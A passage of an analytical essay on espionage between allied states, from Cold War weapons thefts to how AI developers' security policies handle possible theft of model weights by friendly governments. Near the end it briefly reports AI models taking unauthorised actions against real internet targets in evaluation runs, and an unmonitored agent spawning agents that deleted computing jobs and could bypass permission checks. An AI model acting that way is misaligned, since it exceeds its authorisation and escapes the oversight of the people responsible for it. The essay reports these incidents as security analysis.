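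But refused allies do not always steal. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information, even though British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb at Los Alamos. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, and there is no known British operation to steal American designs. Britain had less need to steal than most, since its scientists had come home knowing much of what they needed. It also wanted American cooperation back, which it got in 1958, and a spy scandal would have put that at risk. France likewise built its uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte without American help.

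States also take technology that nobody has refused them. Israel had ordered the Recon/Optical camera, and American aid was paying for it. According to *Economic Espionage*, Cooper's (1996) testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), most of the allies it describes had a more ordinary motive. They wanted American technology so that they could build advanced weapons "without the cost of research and development" and sell them abroad. One of them could not sustain its arms industry on domestic orders, so it had to export, and its main competitors were American.

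Cooper says the most aggressive ally also traded what it collected for political alliances and "alternative sources of arms". A state does that when it fears losing a supplier, and it may have that fear long before any supplier refuses to sell. This fits Israel's founding of LAKAM in 1957, when France was selling it aircraft and a reactor, ten years before the French embargo.

Refusal explains nothing if the word covers every secret an owner keeps, because nobody needs to steal what is freely available. If it means turning down a request, only the Mirage, krytron and Plumbat cases clearly qualify. Refusal therefore helps explain what Israel went after and when, but not why allies spy in general.

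### Access through friendship

The argument that allies have easier access is stronger. In most of the twelve cases, access came through something that good relations had made routine, such as a production licence, a purchasing contract, a flight plan or a posting to a partner's factory. A report to Congress by the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which then coordinated American counterintelligence, says that some allies exploit their "broad access to US institutions". It says they rely mainly on human sources and on elicitation, or drawing information out of people in conversation.

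American officials have described several ways of doing this. The National Counterintelligence Center (2000) warned of "brokered" visits, in which a third party gets foreigners into a plant without the official procedure, and of foreign buyers who ordered the exportable version of a product and had it modified during manufacture to match the restricted one. Firms from friendly countries can also buy an American company. In the late 1980s, according to Cooper, an ally's intelligence service recruited agents at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms to help a struggling company at home. That company also owned an American firm with classified Pentagon contracts. The United States would be much less likely to let a company from a rival country own such a firm.

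Rivals also have insiders. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and Boeing, received a 15-year prison sentence in 2010 for economic espionage on behalf of China's aviation industry. Investigators found 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house, a haul comparable to Frauenknecht's. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive calculated that the pages would fit on one compact disc, assuming they were plain typed text. Engineering drawings take up more space, but a cheap USB drive would still hold a great many.

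The most common approach today does not depend on an alliance either. The Pentagon agency that oversees security at defence contractors found that 28 percent of reported collection attempts began with a résumé sent to a company (DCSA, 2026). Anyone can apply for a job, although applicants from friendly countries may find it easier to get one.

Friendly states have an advantage with sympathetic insiders such as Kadish, who can tell themselves they are not betraying anyone. But sympathy was not always enough, since Israel paid both Frauenknecht and Pollard.

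People with access also need a strong reason to steal. No theft has come to light at the Belgian factory that also made Mirage engines. Thousands of engineers have worked on allied weapons under similar terms, and most presumably took nothing important.

### How severely governments punish allies

Governments treat friendly states mildly. In these twelve cases, the harshest measure against a state for the spying itself was the expulsion of an attaché or, if Clarke's account is right, an arbitration award. After the Mirage affair, the Swiss defence ministry was soon willing to work with Israel again. In 1979 and 1980, Israeli instructors flew training missions with Swiss Mirage pilots, according to JTA's *Furor Over Swiss-Israeli Connection* (1982). The ministry chose them for their long experience with the aircraft and did not tell the foreign ministry or parliament's foreign affairs committee.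 When a Zurich newspaper disclosed the arrangement, critics objected on grounds of Swiss neutrality.

The people who spy for friendly states have fared less consistently. Pollard spent 30 years in custody, and Frauenknecht received four and a half years at hard labour. But JTA's *Two Sentenced in Switzerland on Charges of Spying for Israel* reports that a Zurich court gave suspended sentences of three and five months to a mechanic and a clerk who had copied secret papers for Israel from their employer, an Egyptian-controlled engineering firm. The court also fined them $70 each. Years later, a Mossad agent who had tried to bug the telephone of a Lebanese-born Swiss man also received a suspended sentence of 12 months. Swissinfo's *Mossad agent gets 12-month suspended sentence* reports that Prime Minister Ehud Barak welcomed the outcome.

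Those sentences look like favours to Israel, but the difference in harm could explain why they were much lighter than Frauenknecht's. The spying in those cases did little direct damage to Switzerland's own defences or industry, whereas his theft threatened the country's access to foreign weapons designs.

Leniency also occurs where there is no friendship to protect. In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian agents whose tasks included collecting economic and technological information, and the United States sent them to Russia in a prisoner exchange the following month. In another case, a court convicted two executives of a Taiwanese company of stealing adhesive formulas from the American firm Avery Dennison. Each faced up to ten years in prison, but the National Counterintelligence Center reports that they received probation, with six months of home detention for one of them. The company's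 penalties were much heavier, with a $5 million fine and an $80 million civil judgment. Because the theft was private, the executives' light sentences are unlikely to have been meant to placate a foreign government.

There is direct evidence in only a few cases that diplomacy or business softened the official response. Brzezinski wanted to steer the press away from the CIA's information on NUMEC, Washington overlooked Pakistan's enrichment programme once it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan, and Korea Aerospace Industries asked prosecutors to go easy on the Indonesians. There are simpler reasons for the mild response in the other cases. Colonel Alon was a diplomat, the Dutch court sent Khan's summons to the wrong address, and the European Commission was embarrassed.

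### Official surveys

Cooper's testimony, the best-known official survey of espionage by allies, covers five countries under the letters A to E. Later writers sometimes overstate it by citing it as proof that five allies were spying on the United States. American officials had no indication that Country E's intelligence service was targeting the United States, but they worried that technology sent there would leak to countries Washington would not sell to. Country D had no official foreign intelligence service, and its government got much of its economic intelligence from private companies. Country C's service helped its industry less actively than Country B's did.

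The GAO did not name the countries. The Federation of American Scientists posted online a summary of the testimony, GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), with a note identifying the first four as Israel, France, Germany and Japan. The note calls this "RUMINT", a joking term for intelligence based on rumour. Israel and France are plausible because the GAO had named both in 1992, in testimony also titled *Economic Espionage*. That testimony stated that spying by the Soviet Union, France and Israel had saved those countries billions of dollars and many years of research. It also acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether a government was behind a given theft.

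The survey overlaps with the famous cases, so adding the GAO's findings to them would count some cases twice. Of Cooper's eight examples for Country A, one concerns a government employee paid for classified documents, and another concerns plans for a reconnaissance system that reached a contractor in that country. These are almost certainly Pollard and Recon/Optical. Most of the other examples involve suspicions, investigations or targets, with no confirmed loss.

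Other official judgments are similarly broad. *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* quotes John Davitt, a former head of the Justice Department's internal security section, as saying that American specialists regarded Israel's intelligence service as the second most active foreign service in the United States during the Cold War. He was describing activity of all kinds, including legal collection, so his statement is weak evidence about theft.

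Surveys that give figures mostly count reports from defence contractors. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, commercial and individual collectors accounted for 58 percent of the suspicious activity reported in 1999, governments for 22 percent, and government-affiliated institutes, laboratories and universities for 20 percent. Secrecy News' *DSS Views Foreign Collection of U.S. Technology* reports that the Defense Security Service linked 106 countries to suspicious activity in 2005, up from 90 the year before. Many of these countries must have been friendly or neutral, since the United States does not have 106 rivals. But a suspicious incident may be just an unsolicited email asking for technical data, and the rise may reflect more diligent reporting by contractors.

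Since then, official attention has moved towards China and Russia. The 2011 report called them the most aggressive collectors of American economic secrets, and six of the seven cases that courts decided under the Economic Espionage Act in fiscal year 2010 involved China. The report covered allies in a two-sentence section and named none of them. Joel Brenner, a former head of the office that wrote it, told The Washington Times (2011) that it was referring to the French and the Israelis, among others. A classified National Intelligence Estimate in 2013 reportedly named Israel, France and Russia, but found that China's cyber-espionage was the most frequent, according to Security Magazine.

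This emphasis has continued in 2026. The intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment, published in March, focuses on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The National Interest (2026). In a January announcement, DCSA called the collectors "adversaries" but attributed 43 percent of incidents to East Asia and the Pacific, which includes China as well as American allies such as Japan. The figure therefore can't show how much of the activity came from friendly countries.

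According to a leak reported by NBC News in June 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had raised its rating of the Israeli spying threat to "critical", its highest level. Arab News' *Pentagon raises threat of Israeli spying to ‘critical’* (2026) reports that officials were worried about Israeli efforts to learn what the Trump administration was planning in the Middle East. The leaked report did not concern weapons technology, and the White House and Israel both rejected it. The Jerusalem Post's *US denies Pentagon leak on Israeli espionage, blames anti-Iran war sources* reports that Israeli officials repeated their denial of any spying since Pollard. It also reports the usual argument that the two countries share so much that Israel has no need to spy. That argument is weak because the United States was already sharing intelligence with Israel when Pollard began copying documents,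 and because governments rarely share their private deliberations.

### The cases that stay hidden

Every case in the table either failed or became public. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive notes that many victims learn of a theft only years later, and that companies often keep quiet when they do find out. In 2011 no law required them to report a theft. They feared for their reputation with investors and did not want to offend potential customers by accusing a foreign government. The fear of offending customers is probably stronger with allies, since an allied government is often the customer, as Israel was for Recon/Optical.

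The hidden cases distort several columns of the table. Discovery times look too short because thefts that are still secret do not appear at all. Kadish's, which began in 1979, would have been missing until 2008. The methods may look too clumsy because a spy who carries out five suitcases of paper is easier to catch than one who takes a few pages. The penalties probably look too heavy because a trial makes a case public, while a quiet warning or a cancelled visa usually does not. This makes it especially hard to test whether governments are lenient with allies.

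The United States, Israel or both are involved in ten of the twelve cases, and Israel is the proven or suspected beneficiary in seven. This is partly because the United States publishes court records, congressional audits and declassified files on a scale that few other countries match, and because campaigners such as Grant Smith have spent years suing for files about Israel. Nobody has put comparable effort into uncovering German or Japanese intelligence collection, so the table is not evidence that Israel spies on its allies more than other countries do. The official surveys have the same limitation, because they count foreign collection against the United States but not American collection against allies.

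A proper test of the three explanations would also have to include allies that asked for a technology and were refused, and licences and joint programmes that ran for years without a theft, to see how often theft followed. Undiscovered thefts would still cause errors. Britain appears to be a refused ally that did not steal, but the public record would look the same if it had stolen without being discovered.

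## Allied states in the threat models of AI developers

AI developers keep their models' weights secret, and other states might want them as much as Israel once wanted engine drawings. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Although public warnings about theft mostly name rival states, the developers' written policies do not indicate that they plan only for adversaries. Anthropic and Google define attackers mainly by skill and resources, and OpenAI does not publicly define them at all. More importantly, none of the three publicly claims it could now stop a capable state, whether friend or rival, that was determined to steal its weights.

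Little has been published on the theft of AI models by friendly governments. None of the three companies discusses the possibility in its safety framework, so most of the evidence must come from their general rules and from the older cases.

### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND, an American research organisation, ranked attackers by capability in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report describes five levels of operation, each comparable to the work of a team with a given size, budget and amount of time.

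| Level | Typical attacker | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state service, on an ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

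A developer at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers up to level 3, and the other security levels work the same way. An attacker's level doesn't depend on nationality, so a French or Israeli service has the same level as a Russian one with the same means.

An ally's access makes espionage cheaper, and a scale based on resources can fail to reflect this. Israel apparently paid Frauenknecht $200,000 for a complete engine file, and it probably spent far less on the documents Kadish borrowed from a library. RAND partly accounts for this by placing insiders at level 3. But an insider who works for a state can be harder to stop than one acting alone, because the state can tell him what to look for, as Yagur did with Kadish.

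AI may also be making states more capable attackers. In a report on the misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, a small friendly state might now manage an attack that would have taken a hundred specialists in 2024.

Developers have mostly adapted RAND's levels rather than replaced them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goal behind each level but not RAND's lists of concrete measures. Google has also added a "Security Level 2+", which builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

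### What the companies commit to

Anthropic sets out its plans in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and gives more detail in regular risk reports. OpenAI's most recent public account of its security is the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026).

| Commitment | Outside attackers covered | Outside attackers not covered | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current protections | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | State programmes that specifically target it; about ten groups with state-like means | Only those without access to systems that process weights |
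| Anthropic's recommendation to the industry, once AI can automate research | Strongest plausible attackers, including top-tier states | Those bound by a credible safety regime | Everyone, including the chief executive |
| Google, for models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Well-resourced attackers that are not states | Capable states | Covered |
| Google, once AI can replace any of its AI research teams | Ordinary operations by leading state services | Top-priority state operations | Covered |
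| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Screening, training and monitoring |

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic does not claim to stop such people. Frauenknecht, Kadish and Pollard would all have counted as sophisticated insiders by this definition. Khan might not have at first, but he would have once he was translating the German designs.

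Until May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It justified the wider exclusion by saying that the harm it feared was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It argued that these people were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats its safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal one. The argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, but it does not cover a state that wants the model for itself.

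*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is of the company's next risk report, describes much the same limits. According to the summary, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new attack methods.

Anthropic recommends far stronger security once AI can do the work of top research teams. Developers would then have to argue convincingly that even users "backed by top-tier states" could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. They would also need controls on their most privileged staff, up to the chief executive. Such controls would have applied to the alleged thief at NUMEC, who was the company's president. But Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these recommendations alone. When it introduced the current version of the policy, it said it had earlier expected strong protection against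 misuse by states to be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve.

The recommendation exempts members of a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. They would still have to treat an ally outside the regime as a threat, but not a rival inside it. The exception makes sense if the concern is catastrophe, because a member that stole a model would presumably handle it under similar rules. It is less convincing as a prediction about who will steal, since the buyer that deceived Euratom in the Plumbat affair was inside the Community.

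Google weighs security against innovation more openly. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but recommends only SL2+ for such a model because it thinks automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, so stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. For models that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4, the first level aimed at state intelligence services, only once a model can replace whole research teams. Google may settle for less than it recommends if its security matches that of other developers' comparable models.

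Both companies begin by asking who could use a model to do catastrophic harm, not who would want one. An ally might want a stolen model to analyse intelligence or help its arms industry. Neither use is the kind of catastrophe the companies plan for, so they could leave such an ally out of their analysis however likely it was to try to steal a model.

OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening and continuous monitoring, but it does not say which outside attackers these should stop. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the EU asks developers to specify this. OpenAI describes its framework as a public summary of a longer document it keeps under that code, and it may have specified the attackers in that document. Some secrecy is fair, because a published limit would show attackers where the defences end, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether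 the security is adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's April 2025 safety policy, raised the same complaint. OpenAI is preparing another version of that policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Whom the public warnings name

Companies are much more specific about nationality when they describe attacks they have detected. In September 2026 Anthropic reported misuse of its Claude models tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic also accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. They probably did this by distillation, training one model on another's answers, which a company can do as a customer without obtaining the weights.

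Anthropic's plans make the same division between friends and rivals. In its safety roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic hopes for industry-wide safety without slowing "the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies". Most American allies are democracies, so they are in the group that Anthropic does not want to slow.

It is reasonable for AI developers to name the countries linked to known incidents, and no allied government is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights. But Kadish's case shows that this is weak evidence that none has tried. AI companies also have a commercial reason not to accuse allied governments, because they sell to them.

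A company's staff may overlook espionage by allies even if its policy is neutral. If its warnings are all about China, employees may report an odd request from a Chinese researcher and ignore the same request from a British or Israeli one. None of the companies' documents shows that this happens, but most of Khan's colleagues similarly failed to suspect him.

### Refused and restricted access

AI developers have begun to withhold products, as France did with the Mirage 5. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it hoped to prevent attacks on banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems. The model's successor, Mythos 5, is also available only by invitation.

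The stated danger was criminals and hostile states, but an invitation-only release also excludes uninvited friendly governments. Britain is the clearest example of an ally that was given access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 in July 2026 with its normal safeguards removed, so Britain did not need to steal the model to find out what it could do.

Even this access had limits. In ten of the institute's 122 test runs, AI models acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions, and an OpenAI model took the rest. Three other incidents had already come to light at an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and asked its partners to adopt stricter practices. The pause was sensible and has since ended,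 but it showed allied governments that a foreign company can suspend their access at short notice.

An ally can buy most of what Mythos 5 offers, because Anthropic sells Fable 5, which has the same weights but more filters that block dangerous requests. Paying for Fable 5 is cheaper and safer than stealing the weights. This is the greatest difference from the case of the 50 Mirages, which France refused to deliver at any price.

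However, a subscription does not give a government everything it might want. The filters may refuse military or intelligence work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is also moving towards retaining data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. A foreign ministry might object to an American company holding its questions for a month, much as Israel objected to inspections of its uranium.

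In February 2026 Anthropic described Claude Gov, a version of Claude for American officials that refuses fewer requests related to national security. It ran on classified American networks, its users needed at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic did not monitor how they used it. Few allied officials could have met the conditions for access, so some may feel they are getting a more restricted product.

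Anthropic recognises that restrictions can encourage theft. Tighter customer checks, limits on private use and defences against distillation make it harder to use a model without its safeguards, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. This applies to any excluded user, but an ally that has been refused may have better opportunities to steal them than a rival.

### Hosts, contractors and sympathetic staff

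To run a model in a data centre abroad, the developer has to place a copy of the weights in a building subject to another country's laws, much as licensed production placed SNECMA's engine drawings at Sulzer. In 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Britain, all friendly to the United States. The host government can influence who builds, guards and supplies such a site, and it may have legal powers over the local operator.

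The comparison is imperfect because Sulzer's engineers had to read the drawings to build the engine, while a data centre's staff can keep the machines running without reading the weights. Encryption and isolated computing can reduce what a host sees, but they are much less certain to stop a host government with years of physical access. Anthropic warned in August that new computing capacity was coming from providers whose security varied, and in October it added goals for the physical security of data centres as its own building programme grew.

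In April 2026, the month Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key, which let them use the model for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody reached the weights. No foreign government is known to have been involved. But Anthropic had chosen its users carefully and still lost control through another firm's staff, much as Urenco's partners did through FDO.

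Vetting by contractors is another common feature. Roughly 50,000 people employed by outside vendors had helped train Anthropic's models over the previous year, and only the vendors had vetted them. These workers saw the models' answers but not their weights, so most would be of little use to a state that wanted to copy a model. The danger grows if a worker's duties change and nobody repeats the vetting, as happened with Khan.

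Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to models and internal information. This is good for safety, because a company should not be the only judge of its own models. It also brings in invited visitors who have technical skills and a reason to ask questions, like the Israeli officers at Recon/Optical. Evaluators don't need to see everything, though, and the company can decide in advance what access each one needs.

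Sympathetic employees are the hardest to plan for. An AI researcher could sympathize with a friendly democracy that seemed to be falling behind, as Frauenknecht and Kadish did with Israel. Background checks look for things like debts, lies and hostile contacts, so they might find nothing wrong with such a person. Anthropic's definition of insiders is useful here because it depends on their access, regardless of their sympathies.

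### What is different about model weights

A stolen model leaves no inventory difference of the kind that raised the alarm at NUMEC, because the developer still has all its weights.

The nearest equivalent to nuclear accounting is measuring the data that leaves the building. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, because its model weights take up several terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to transfer, which gives defenders time to notice. These limits do not apply to a storage drive carried out by hand, and a two-terabyte drive would fit in a pocket, compared with the 20 crates Frauenknecht needed.

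Detection depends on records of who did what, and these can have gaps. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an open-ended task to an AI agent that nobody was monitoring. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion. If they had copied files instead, there would have been no damage to notice. Controls now exist that would very likely have blocked the agents from bypassing permission checks, but monitoring still did not cover everyone in August.

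Building from a stolen design can also expose the theft. The Nesher looked like a Mirage, and Pakistan's purchases from Urenco's suppliers attracted attention. A stolen model could run on a secret government network without any sign visible to outsiders. Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal tampering with a model in the company's own systems, but not that a copy was running elsewhere.

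A government with enough suitable chips might also be able to run a stolen model within days, whereas Pakistan's centrifuges and Israel's Neshers each took more than two years. But many allies have far less computing power than the leading American companies, so they might be able to run only a few copies.

A stolen copy of a model would also soon be out of date. The Atar drawings helped Israel build fighters for about four years, whereas a leading model may lose most of its advantage within a year. The blogger at ai.rud.is thinks the openly available GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5. Even if that overstates GLM 5.3's ability, an ally that can wait some months for a comparable free model has less reason to risk a scandal. It might still want an insider who could supply each new model or the research methods behind it.

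### Objections to treating allies as a threat

Defences strong enough to stop China's attacks over the internet would generally stop France's too. Anthropic took several general measures in 2026 that would also help against insiders, such as reducing the number of accounts with standing access to weights and blocking outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But an ally's best route may be an invitation, a contract or a shared building, and a company that thinks only about hackers could leave those routes open while it improves its other defences.

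Developers can reasonably rank allies below rivals, because security staff have limited time and theft by an ally may do less harm. France is less likely than North Korea to use a stolen model against American hospitals. In most of the older cases, the victim lost exclusivity, money or bargaining power, but the stolen technology did not reach an enemy. The important exception is Khan's later sale of centrifuge technology to other states. A model stolen by an ally could also reach others, since it would sit on servers the developer cannot protect, and it would probably lack its original safeguards.

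The harm from a theft also depends on what the stolen model can do. Anthropic's recommendations for automated research partly concern rapid changes in the global balance of power. If a friendly state stole a model that could greatly speed up weapons development, the theft might alarm that state's neighbours and start a race even if nobody misused the model.

Treating allies as a threat could lead companies to distrust foreign employees. That would be unfair to the great majority, and AI developers recruit researchers worldwide. David Tenenbaum's experience at the US Army's tank command shows how much harm suspicion based on background can do. Nationality is also a poor guide to who steals. Frauenknecht was Swiss, and Smyth, Kadish and Pollard were American. Of the insiders against whom there is strong evidence, only Khan was a foreigner where he worked. Controls that apply to everyone with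 access, such as approval by a second person, are fairer and would have been more relevant to these cases.

Another objection is that governments could remove their allies' motive to spy by sharing with them, as the United States may have done when it resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain. The UK AI Security Institute's work with Anthropic follows the same principle on a small scale. This work need not put the model's weights at risk, because under Anthropic's practices for outside cyber tests, the evaluator connects to the model remotely and never holds a copy.

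Sharing has not always prevented spying between allies, however, as the Pollard and Recon/Optical cases suggest. Agreed access is likely to work best when an ally mainly wants to know what a model can do. It will be less useful to a government that wants to use the model in private, change it, or keep it if the supplier cuts off service.
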